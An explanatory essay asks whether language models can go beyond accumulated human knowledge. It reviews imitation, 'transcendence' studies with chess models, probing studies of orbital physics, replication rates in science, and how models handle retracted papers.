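# Is intelligence bounded by accumulated human knowledge? What a very capable reasoner could and could not discover

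## The question and the three claims inside it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from text that people wrote. Developers collect a huge amount of it, from textbooks and journal papers to forum arguments, and adjust the program until it predicts that text well. Some researchers expect descendants of these programs to reach superintelligence, which means reasoning far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Others doubt this, usually because the training text contains many human errors and leaves out whatever nobody knows yet.

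On the Effective Altruism Forum, Connor Blake asked whether a model wouldn't level off near human intelligence, since "the training set also only knows so much". Blake added that humans make mistakes and understand most situations incompletely, and that language is too imprecise to make up the difference. Tom's Guide makes a similar argument in *The ‘Hapsburg AI’ effect*, saying that AI might get better at using human knowledge without going fundamentally beyond it, because the models run no laboratory experiments and have no experience outside text.

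In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) state the same doubt as a definition. A task is beyond a language model's reach, they say, if it requires going outside the region that blends of the training examples can cover (the convex hull of the training data), causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not encode, or information later than the training data. Their evidence is one electrical experiment. They measured a short circuit with diodes across it, then had a language model generate data for the same set-up, once from the circuit values alone and once from the full procedure. The generated readings obeyed Ohm's law, which relates voltage to current and resistance, to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms. The real readings deviated from it by about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms, as readings with independent noise will. This is a real failure by the model, and a useful way to detect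 faked data. But it is weak support for the general thesis, because the model had no access to the apparatus. A physicist without access would also have had to make up the readings, though they would have done so more convincingly.

The question of whether accumulated human knowledge bounds intelligence involves at least three separate claims, and people often defend one while their opponents attack another. The imitation claim is that a system trained to imitate humans cannot outperform them. The record claim is that no reasoner can learn more than the human record already contains, where the human record means everything people have written down or measured and stored, including errors. The experiment claim is that new knowledge of the world outside the text requires new tests, and that thinking, however good, cannot make those tests go much faster.

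A hypothetical cancer that no doctor can cure shows how these claims differ. If only the imitation claim holds, a model trained to write what oncologists write treats patients only as well as the best oncologist. But another system, which learned by a different method, could still discover a drug that nobody had thought of by reasoning from published chemistry, and that drug could cure the patients who take it.

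Suppose only the record claim is true. A 1974 case report that no living oncologist has read describes a cure for a disease. A model trained on everything oncologists have written finds the report and outdoes all of them without a new trial. It cannot find a cure for the next disease, for which no such report exists. New trial data would not help, because in this scenario no reasoner can make sense of results unlike those already recorded.

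If only the experiment claim holds, the model diagnoses better than the doctors it learned from and proposes treatments that appear in no paper. But someone still has to test the treatments on patients to find out which ones work, and that takes about as long as it would without the model, so knowledge keeps growing only as fast as the trials allow.

The word "contains" in the record claim has two possible meanings. In the cancer example, it meant that somebody had written the thing down. It can also mean that the record implies the thing, whether or not anybody has noticed, in which case the record already contained the drug worked out from published chemistry. The second meaning makes the claim much harder to deny for a reasoner that only reads, but the claim then rules out much less, and how much less depends almost entirely on how much the record implies. Anyone who holds the claim for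 machines must also explain why a machine can't add to the record, as human scientists do every week. The usual answer, that a machine has no laboratory, relies on the experiment claim.

### How developers build current systems

Which claim matters for a real system depends on how its developers made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, describes the stages of development in order.

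Pretraining comes first. Over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and a language model's task is to predict what comes next in each. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a medical example in *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A hospital report describes a patient who became confused and shaky on the third day, and it is about to state the level of ammonia in the blood. The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 percent and "normal" 20 percent, and spreads the rest over other words. The next word turns out to be "normal". The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true word,

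$$-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6,$$

where "elevated" would have cost it only $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$. The training procedure then shifts every parameter (every adjustable number inside the model) very slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty.

The doctor only had to copy down the laboratory's result, while the model had to predict it. A comment under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?*, a forum post that answers no, applies the same point to science. It argues that predicting a paper's results section requires modelling whatever the experiment studied, and that if people could do that, they would not have needed the experiment. The imitation claim describes pretraining, and much of the dispute over the claim is about whether predicting human text amounts to imitating humans or to something harder. Developers also use a more direct kind of imitation called distillation, training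 a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The safety report notes that distillation spreads capabilities cheaply but cannot directly improve on the best existing ones, since it needs a teacher that already has them.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model tries out answers, and the developers strengthen whatever produced the ones that scored well. Sometimes the score comes from people who mark which answers they prefer, so the raters' ability to recognise a good answer matters a great deal. For mathematics and code, the score can come from a verifier, which is anything that can check an answer without a human example of it, such as a proof checker, the rules of a game or a laboratory test. A verifier will accept a correct answer even if no person has ever produced it. So the imitation claim applies to this stage only through the raters, if at all, and the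 record claim is the one at issue.

David Silver, a key developer of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton base a research programme on that difference. In *The Era of Experience* (2025), they write that imitating humans "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics and tasks. They say that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data. They conclude that machines should learn from their own experience, so they accept something close to the imitation claim and reject the record claim.

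Developers have also improved models considerably by letting them work longer on each question. A reasoning system writes out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. The safety report illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A system without the intermediate steps answered "a sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning system tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and settled on the coffee bean. One riddle is limited evidence, but it suggests that the gain came from more work on the same clues, so this stage bears on the record claim, at least where "contains" means "has written down".

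The last step is to connect the model to tools. An AI agent is a model with software that lets it browse the web, operate a computer, keep notes and pursue a goal over many steps. The safety report cites researchers whose AI systems, under high-level human guidance, designed new proteins for medical use, which a physical laboratory later validated. Such a system can help add to the human record, and the experiment claim is about how quickly it can do so.

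### Deduction, induction and abduction

How much a reasoner can learn from facts it already has depends on the kind of inference it makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes deduction, induction and abduction, and one of its examples, an untidy kitchen, can be extended to illustrate all three.

A woman comes down in the morning and finds crumbs, butter, jam and an empty milk carton on the table. If that carton held the only milk in the house, there is none left. This is deduction, which derives what the premises imply, so if they are true, the conclusion must be true. If the table has looked like this on most Saturdays this year, she may expect the same next Saturday. This is induction, which generalises from many cases. She may also conclude that a housemate had a midnight snack and was too tired to clear away. This is abduction, which goes from a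 surprising fact to an explanation of it. But a burglar could have stopped to eat, or a housemate could have arranged the scene as a joke. Philosophers call it underdetermination when several incompatible theories fit all the available data, and here she prefers the snack explanation only because it is the least contrived.

Deduction never goes beyond its premises, so a reasoner that only deduces from the record will find only what the record implies, though that may include a great deal that no person has noticed. Induction and abduction do go beyond their premises, so their conclusions can be wrong. Later evidence can overturn them, which cannot happen to a valid deduction from true premises. In the early nineteenth century, for example, astronomers had already recorded that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed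 that an unknown planet was responsible, but this was a guess until astronomers observed Neptune not much later.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the term "abduction", used it for forming hypotheses and called it "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". The reasoner then uses deduction to draw testable consequences from the hypothesis, and induction to judge it by how many of them hold up. Philosophers today mostly use the word "abduction" for judging which available explanation is best. Peirce's sense is more useful for a question about discovery, but his scheme doesn't explain where the hypothesis comes from, an objection that the encyclopedia's supplement *Peirce on Abduction* traces to a 1958 paper by Harry Frankfurt. In the scheme, someone observes a surprising fact C, notes that C would be a matter of course if A were true, and so has reason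 to suspect A. But A already appears in the second premise, so the reasoner must have thought of it before the inference began.

The modern sense has a related weakness. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the best available explanation may be "the best of a bad lot", because nobody has thought of the true one. A reasoner that can think of more candidates is less likely to miss the true explanation, but having more candidates does not by itself show which one is true.

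### Limits on knowledge and limits on speed

If the record claim is true, a reasoner could never discover some facts, whereas the experiment claim implies only that discovering them would take longer. "AI cannot cure cancer by thinking about it" might mean never or just not this year, and many arguments switch between the two meanings.

A permanent limit need not come from the human record. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by AI Impacts, describes tasks with a "low ceiling", which are so hard that even a superintelligence could not be very good at them. Its example is predicting the behaviour of a human brain. Such a ceiling would hold whatever the reasoner had read. Other limits concern how quickly something can be discovered. If doctors want to know how many patients are alive five years after a treatment, direct observation takes five years, whoever designs the trial. A better designer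 might need fewer trials, or find an early sign that predicts survival, so the experiment claim depends heavily on what "much" means.

### Who holds what

The best-known statement of the experiment claim is *Thinkism* (2008), a post on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium. Kelly uses the title as a name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as cancer. He doesn't object to the idea of machines smarter than people, and he grants that they would speed up science, so the limit he describes is on how fast science can advance. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky took the other side. He concedes that there is a limit to what can be learned from a given amount of data, but he puts it far above what people have learned from the data they had. He imagines a machine that considers Einstein's theory of gravity after seeing a few frames of video of a falling apple.

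The forum posts divide along similar lines. *Limits to Learning* argues that data limits intelligence in both brains and machines. It says that most of what makes a person cleverer than a chimpanzee is a stock of ideas that earlier people found by trial and error, and that a program could master Go in days only because playing against itself gave it almost unlimited data, which reality does not provide. The post is nearer to Kelly than to the record claim, because it allows that a large group of machines could go on collecting data and build up a culture of their own. A commenter objected that some people are far better than others at reusing the same ideas. The reply was that a higher IQ does get more out of given data, but with quickly diminishing returns. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?* disputes the imitation claim, arguing that human text includes the output of processes no human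 can match, such as chess programs.

Researchers in the industry also disagree. The Decoder, in *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, reported that Silver regards language models as fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge, and that he had left Google DeepMind to found a company focused on learning by trial and error. It also reported that some of his former colleagues, and many people at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect much more progress from language models. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, drafted in early 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares see no theoretical obstacle to a student exceeding its teacher, although they thought the models of the time were "not quite there yet". A later note on the same page mentions signs of novel mathematical work.

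## How a model trained on human behaviour can outperform the humans

A model that learns only to reproduce what people do would, if it did so perfectly, reproduce their blunders too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that such a model can hardly do better than the people if it picks its answers in one way, but may outperform them if it picks them in another. They then tested this on models that had learned chess from weak players.

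### Averages and votes

The proof is about $k$ experts, where an "expert" is anybody whose behaviour is in the training data, however bad they are at the task. Given an input $x$, such as a chess position, expert $i$ chooses the output $y$, such as a move, with probability $f_i(y|x)$. Each training example comes from a random expert, with all of them equally likely. A model with unlimited data and a perfect fit then ends up with the average of the experts,

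$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x).$$

Every move also has a reward, which measures how good it is, and $R(f)$ is the average reward of a player who moves according to $f$. Transcendence means that the trained model gets a higher $R$ than each of the experts.

Suppose the model picks its moves with the frequencies it has learned. Its average reward is then just the average of the experts' rewards:

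$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so under these assumptions no amount of data will produce transcendence, and the imitation claim is provably true.

But nobody has to use the model this way. The software that runs a language model uses a rule to choose an option from the model's probabilities, and the usual rule has a setting called temperature, written $\tau$. The software raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities stay the same, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 the probability of the most likely option approaches 1.

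Take a single player who finds the right move 60 percent of the time and otherwise plays one of four wrong moves, each 10 percent of the time. A model of this player that samples at $\tau = 1$ is also right 60 percent of the time. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is right with probability

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.36}{0.40} = 0.9,$$

and if it always takes the top choice, it is right 100 percent of the time. The model has learned nothing except this player's habits, and it never makes the player's mistakes.

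The player doesn't need to be right 60 percent of the time. A player who is right only 30 percent of the time, with the other 70 percent spread evenly over four wrong moves, also produces a perfect model, because each wrong move gets only 17.5 percent. But the method fails when the player makes a consistent mistake. If the player is right 40 percent of the time and otherwise always plays the same wrong move, the model's top choice is wrong every time, and sampling would have done better. For the same reason, the model repeats an error that most people share.

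With several experts, taking the top choice amounts to a vote. For example, two players might each find the right move 40 percent of the time. In the remaining 60 percent, one plays a bad move on the left of the board and the other plays a bad move on the right. Copying either player's most frequent move would mean playing a bad one. But averaging the two players gives the right move 40 percent and each bad move 30 percent, so the top choice is right.

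Zhang and colleagues also prove that the vote works for experts who are each perfect on some positions and guess at random on all others. Suppose there are ten experts and five possible moves, and only one expert understands the position. The right move gets 10 percent of the vote from that expert and 18 percent from the nine who guess, for a total of 28 percent, while each wrong move gets 18 percent. That gap is enough with unlimited data, but noise could easily hide it when there are few examples, a case the theorem does not cover.

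### Learning chess from weak players

This matters only if real people tend to make different mistakes from one another. To find out whether they do, Zhang and colleagues collected about a billion games played on lichess.org in 2023. They trained three ChessFormer models, one only on games by players rated up to 1000, one on players up to 1300 and one on players up to 1500. The ratings use the Glicko-2 system, which estimates strength from results. The training data gave the games as text ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6"), without the board, the rules or the ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

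At a temperature of 0.001, where a model practically always plays its top choice, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model limited to 1000 therefore gained about 500 rating points. Under standard rating formulas, a player with that large an advantage scores about 95 percent of the available game points. The gain disappeared at high temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model limited to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on at any temperature.

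The gain came from a small number of positions. The researchers compared the 1000 model's moves in 100 games with those it would have made at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players lose. They play reasonably for most of the game and then make one awful move, which differs from player to player.

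Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model gained nothing because its players disagreed too little. They measured how evenly the players' moves spread over the legal options in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. The spread was widest in the games up to 1000 and narrowest in the games up to 1500. On their account, a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player with noise added, but a 1500 player isn't a noisy 2000 player. Presumably hardly any of the 1500 players had the ideas they needed to play better, and a vote can remove errors but can't supply missing ideas. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three data sets, and the researchers could measure the spread only in openings, early middlegames and endgames, because almost every other position occurs only once.

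The chess result refutes the imitation claim as people usually state it, but not the weaker claim that a pure imitator can't go beyond what its sources get right often enough for the right answer to win a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues write that their results offer no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not have devised.

Later chess work also suggests that a model's strength depends heavily on whose games it learns from. The main model in *CHSM8* (2026) is another transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that learned only by prediction and uses no search. It scored 89 percent of the points in 200 games against the ChessFormer limited to 1500. The paper attributes the expected gap to the ChessFormer's weak training games, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

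### Specialists, and facts that nobody wrote down

A chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky already outperforms every individual it learned from, at least in breadth. Voting doesn't explain this very well, because most people know nothing about cryptography and a vote on it would often give the wrong answer. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the people it learned from. The first, skill denoising, is voting. In skill selection, the model answers each question the way people who know that subject would. In skill generalization, it combines what different people know into an answer that none of them had.

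They tested all three in an invented world. They took a network of real facts from the public database Wikidata and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could have been trained on the facts before. Then they simulated experts who each knew part of the network, generated simple sentences from each expert's beliefs, trained language models on the sentences and tested the models by having them complete facts.

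In the test of skill denoising, each expert knew the truth about as little as 20 percent of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. With 100 such experts, the model answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The improvement is striking, but the researchers generated the experts' errors independently, which is the best possible case for a vote.

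Skill selection can work without lowering the temperature at all, because it drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60 percent. If both write equally often about both fields, a model that samples from the average also scores 60. But suppose that four out of five texts about law come from the lawyer, and four out of five about cryptography from the cryptographer. The model then scores

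$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78,$$

well above either of them. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of transcendence requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$ and $g(a|x)$ is the probability that a text about $x$ comes from $a$. In words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to be the one writing about it.

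In the invented world, a model trained on enough experts came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts. Accuracy rose the more strictly the experts kept to what they knew. Real writers do this to varying degrees, probably quite strictly in journal articles but not in comment sections.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) provides some evidence from chess. Its model contains several sub-networks, each fine-tuned on one grandmaster's games, and routes between them as it plays. It beat models of the same size and training budget whose sub-networks were trained on randomly shuffled games, so keeping each player's games separate helped. But no part of it plays as well as a grandmaster. The best single-player networks scored around 0.6 against Stockfish's weakest setting, so a model trained to imitate experts can still play far worse than they do.

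Skill generalization was much harder. Each expert knew one small region of the network and wrote nothing false, but the test questions needed two facts from different regions. For example, working out where a film's director was born might require one expert's knowledge of who directed the film and another's knowledge of that director's birthplace. The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, had learned the single facts almost perfectly. Its training data also included 80,000 two-step facts that one expert could know alone. On questions that crossed between experts, it scored 34 percent, compared with 20 percent for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised the score to 37 percent.

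When Abreu and colleagues let the model write out the intermediate step (name the director first, then the birthplace), it scored over 60 percent. They point out that this turns generalization into selection, since each written step is a fact that some expert knew. The result also bears on the two meanings of "contains" in the record claim, because the training text implied every answer, yet a model that knew nearly all the premises missed about two thirds of the conclusions until it could write out the intermediate step.

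### Predicting Brahe, or predicting Mars

All three routes start from something that at least one human source got right. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model gains an ability that none of the sources had in any form. The other main argument against the imitation claim is that prediction can produce such new abilities too.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument with the example of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets night after night in the late 1500s but never worked out the laws behind them. They imagine a model trained only on texts from before 1601 that has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Mars sometimes appears to reverse direction across the sky, and the model is penalised whenever it gets the date of a reversal wrong. Training will therefore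 strengthen whatever inside the model helps it predict where Mars is going. Brahe's ignorance of the laws doesn't limit what the model can learn, because he, like the doctor with the ammonia reading, only had to copy down a result.

This argument seems right to the extent that the human record contains measurements. It gets around the theorem about averages because the model is then imitating measurements rather than human judgements. But it shows only which abilities training would reward, not whether present models can acquire them. Journals like Brahe's are also a very small part of a real training set, so a model can probably reduce its total penalty more easily by getting better at predicting ordinary prose.

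Predicting where Mars will be is also different from understanding why it moves as it does. Johannes Kepler used Brahe's data to show that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to forecast their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law also explains the motion of cannonballs and the tides. A model could learn to predict Brahe's observations as well as Kepler's ellipses do without discovering Newton's law.

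In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran almost exactly this test. They simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On systems it had not seen, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect). They then trained it further on a small number of true forces so that it could predict the rest. This should have been easy if the model was already using something like Newton's law to predict positions.

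The force predictions were poor. The researchers also trained the model to predict the strength of the force across thousands of solar systems, and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. In five samples of solar systems the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)),$$

which doesn't involve distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true masses and positions led the same program to the correct law all five times, so the search itself was not at fault. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had picked up a collection of local tricks.

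The researchers found something similar in the board game Othello. Their models almost always predicted legal moves. When they trained the models further to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often contained errors, but these typically left the set of legal moves unchanged. The models had learned about as much of the board as next-move prediction required.

The team also tested three commercial language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each got the full path of a planet in five solar systems with 10 of the 450 force values filled in, and had to supply the rest. Most of the answers were bad. The models had certainly read about Newton's law, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. The test was small and the models are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current ones. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real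 world?* (2025), Vafa says the team asked only whether models have moved from prediction to understanding so far, and made no claim about whether they can.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how Vafa's team encoded the data. The team cut each axis into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an arbitrary label, so the model did not receive coordinates as numbers. It had to work out from the data which bins were neighbours, and it managed this only roughly ($R^2$ about 0.86). Without knowing accurately where the bins lay, it could hardly compute distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

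Liu and colleagues supplied plain coordinates and added some noise during training, which taught the model to recover from its own small errors. On a simpler set of orbits, their model learned to predict well, and it did so by learning Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. When it could see the last 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). When they restricted it to the last two positions, they could read the force better than the dimensions of the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force.

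The work explains well why the first model failed, but I would not call it a machine discovering gravity. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that, under Newton's laws, two successive positions determine the next one. They also had to know about force to look for it inside the network, which did not produce an equation. Finding a quantity inside a network is also an easier test than the one Vafa and colleagues set, which was whether the model relies on that quantity in a new task.

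The Keplerian model predicted orbits better than the Newtonian one, which is the most awkward result for the Brahe argument. Fitting an ellipse through many points is more robust to noise than calculating forces step by step, so training that rewards only accurate orbits does not favour Newton's law. A model could forecast Mars better than Brahe, which is enough to break the imitation claim, without having learned anything about gravity. Learning the law improves predictions only when the same model must also predict things that don't follow a familiar ellipse, such as cannonballs and tides. Ordinary pretraining text describes orbits, cannonballs and tides, so it favours learning what they have in common more than training on orbits alone does. Neither of the orbit experiments tests whether that is enough for a large language model to learn the law.

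## What errors, contradictions and gaps in the human record do to a reasoner

The chess models outplayed weak players because the players made different blunders, which cancelled out in a vote. Voting works less well on the human record as a whole, because many of its errors are widely shared and unpublished results are missing from it.

### Repeated errors and missing results

Suppose a researcher tests whether a supplement improves memory, and only one in ten claims of this kind is true. Her study has 80 percent power, which means that it gives a positive result 80 percent of the time if the supplement works. If the supplement doesn't work, the study still gives a positive result 5 percent of the time. After a positive result, the probability that the supplement works is

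$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64.$$

A second positive study raises this to about 97 percent if its errors are independent of the first study's, because a useless supplement is unlikely to produce two false positives in a row. But if both teams used the same faulty memory test, so that the second result was bound to match the first, the probability stays at 64 percent, even after a hundred such studies. If a false positive in the first study gives the second an even chance of repeating it, the probability rises only to 74 percent. Similarly, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that advice from an AI system helps a person less the more the AI's information overlaps with what they already know, even if they use the advice perfectly.

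A careful reader might notice that both papers used the same memory test and discount the second. A missing result is harder to allow for. Suppose the supplement is useless and 20 teams test it independently. On average, one will get a positive result by chance. If that team publishes and the other 19 don't, a reader finds one well-designed positive study and calculates a 64 percent probability that the supplement works. With all 20 results, the reader would put the probability at practically zero, since a supplement that worked would have produced about 16 positive results. The published paper contains no mistake, so reading it more carefully won't help. A reader who knew that 20 teams had tried, and that journals print only the first success, would arrive at about 15 percent, but usually nobody has recorded how many teams tried.

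### How often published findings replicate

The largest recent check on published findings comes from SCORE, which was funded by the American defence research agency DARPA and grew to 865 researchers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The researchers drew papers at random, but could replicate only those for which they had the resources and a willing team. They used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. A typical replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

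Replications gave a statistically significant result in the original direction for 49.3 percent of the papers. They gave a significant result against the original for about 10 percent, and found no clear effect for most of the rest. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. A biologist outside the project told The New York Times (2026) that the low rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

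The figure of one half depends on how replication success is measured. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 different measures and got success rates between 28.6 and 74.8 percent. The highest rate comes from pooling each replication with the original study, so it partly uses the original as evidence for itself. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original was wrong, because the two studies may have differed in a way that affected the result.

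Earlier projects found lower replication rates in other samples. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a 2015 project in which about 36 percent of 100 psychology studies replicated, and a 2012 report in which Begley and Ellis could confirm only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies, or 11 percent. Chauhan mistakenly says that 11 studies were confirmed. Chauhan chose these fields because their replication records are unusually well documented, and thinks parts of mathematics and engineering may be much more reliable.

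The SCORE data also show that results are missing. In a sample of 200 papers, the researchers collected all 3,066 claims that fitted their criteria, significant or not, and estimated that 89.6 percent were significant. In the supplement example, even a field that tested only true claims would get positive results just 80 percent of the time. Chauhan also cites a study of survey experiments that went through one American programme, so the unpublished ones could be counted. A study with strong results had a 40-point higher chance of publication than one that found nothing, and its researchers were 60 points likelier to have written it up at all. A reasoner can therefore infer that many null results are missing and lower its confidence in published findings generally, but it can't tell from this which findings the missing results would have overturned.

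### What models do with bad sources

Some errors in the record come with a correction. When a journal retracts a paper, it normally publishes a notice explaining why. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. The retractions were old enough that the models' training data could have covered them. Even so, the models classified between 82 and 88 percent of the papers as not retracted.

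The models rarely made the opposite mistake. When Thelwall gave them the full text of ordinary articles, they wrongly reported a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 answers, so it would make sense to believe any one of the three models that reported one. At least one model recognised 36 of the 161 retracted papers, compared with the 63 or so expected if their errors had been independent. The models mostly missed the same papers, presumably because their training data overlapped, so asking several models is a poor substitute for asking several independent people.

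The models could not make up for this by judging the papers themselves. When Thelwall asked them whether ordinary published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, all three flagged most of the articles, and one flagged nearly all of them. A spot check found that some of the reported errors were imaginary and others trivial.

Anybody with web access can look up retractions in a public database, but Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, found that the free AI tools of mid-2025 often failed to do so. They asked nine tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including whether and why the journal had retracted it. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for 8 papers. Three tools designed for scientific research didn't answer all five correctly for any paper. Newer systems may well do better,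 and the failure is weak evidence about the limits of the human record, because the record contained the correct answers.

A dispute that nobody has settled is harder to deal with. Certain copper compounds, the cuprates, conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than conventional superconductors, and physicists have argued about why since the late 1980s. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), a panel of 12 experts wrote 67 questions about these materials. Six AI systems answered them in December 2024, and the experts graded the answers without knowing which system wrote each one. Four systems could search the web. The other two drew on 1,726 experimental papers, selected from the references of 15 expert-recommended reviews and some more recent work.

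*Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026) compared systems that used a selected set of papers with systems that searched the web. NotebookLM, a Google product that used the selected papers, did best on balance, completeness and supporting evidence, and a custom-built system with the same papers came second overall. The systems that searched the web tended to mix established theories with very speculative ones, and often cited informal articles or unreviewed preprints.

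This is decent evidence that better sources lead to better answers, but the sources weren't the only difference. The researchers had also told NotebookLM to set out the major points of view and to prefer experiments to theories, and had given it a table of technical terms. Gemini, which searched the open web, still ranked in the top three for balance.

Even with good sources, the systems made some of the most serious mistakes. One answer about how electrons pair in certain cuprates included the early evidence but left out later work that had revised it, although that work was in the collection. The systems also missed relevant experiments when the papers didn't use the question's wording. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that models have improved since then, so these results describe the difficulty better than they measure current systems.

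### A proof that human errors set a floor

In *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (2026), Rodriguez Dominguez argues that a system which learns only from people has a permanent minimum of error, however large it is and however much data it gets. Let $R^*(f)$ be the average error of a model $f$ measured against the truth, and $R_H(f)$ its average error measured against what people say. The lowest possible value of $R^*$ is $R^*_{\text{opt}}$. The floor is

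$$\gamma_H = \inf_{f \,\in\, \arg\min R_H} \big(R^*(f) - R^*_{\text{opt}}\big).$$

Of the models that fit human answers as well as possible, $\gamma_H$ is how far the one closest to the truth falls short of the best possible model. The theorem states that $\gamma_H$ is greater than zero and that, with unlimited data, a trained model's shortfall will never drop below it.

Apart from some technical conditions, the proof assumes that everything the model learns about the truth comes through people, that training finds the best possible fit to what people say, and that $\gamma_H$ is greater than zero. But the last assumption is most of the conclusion. The proof adds only that the trained model ends up among the best fits to human answers, which the second assumption nearly guarantees.

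Human errors produce a floor only if they are consistent enough to change the best fit, so the theorem doesn't show that human error alone produces one. For the chess player whose mistakes are scattered, a model that tries to match as many moves as possible has a floor of zero, even though 40 percent of its training data is wrong.

Rodriguez Dominguez derives the floor in six mathematical frameworks, and at least one of these results is false as stated. According to that result, if human bias varies between options, choosing the one people rate highest must lead to some loss. But if people overrate the best option, they still choose it and lose nothing.

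The version based on information theory is more convincing. It relies on the fact that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. *NL-PAC* (2026) proves a simple case of this. Suppose two possible truths give different answers to a share $D$ of all questions, but people would produce the same training data under either. On each of those questions, any answer is wrong under at least one of the truths. The model's error rates under the two truths therefore add up to at least $D$, so the larger is at least $D/2$, however much data the model gets. Similarly, in the supplement example, a reader finds the same positive paper whether the supplement works and only one team tested it, or 19 other teams also tested it and found no effect.

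This limit is real, but it applies only when a model learns solely from what people pass on. Rodriguez Dominguez also proves that the floor can fall or disappear if the model can run a program, use a measuring instrument or consult some other source that people have not filtered.

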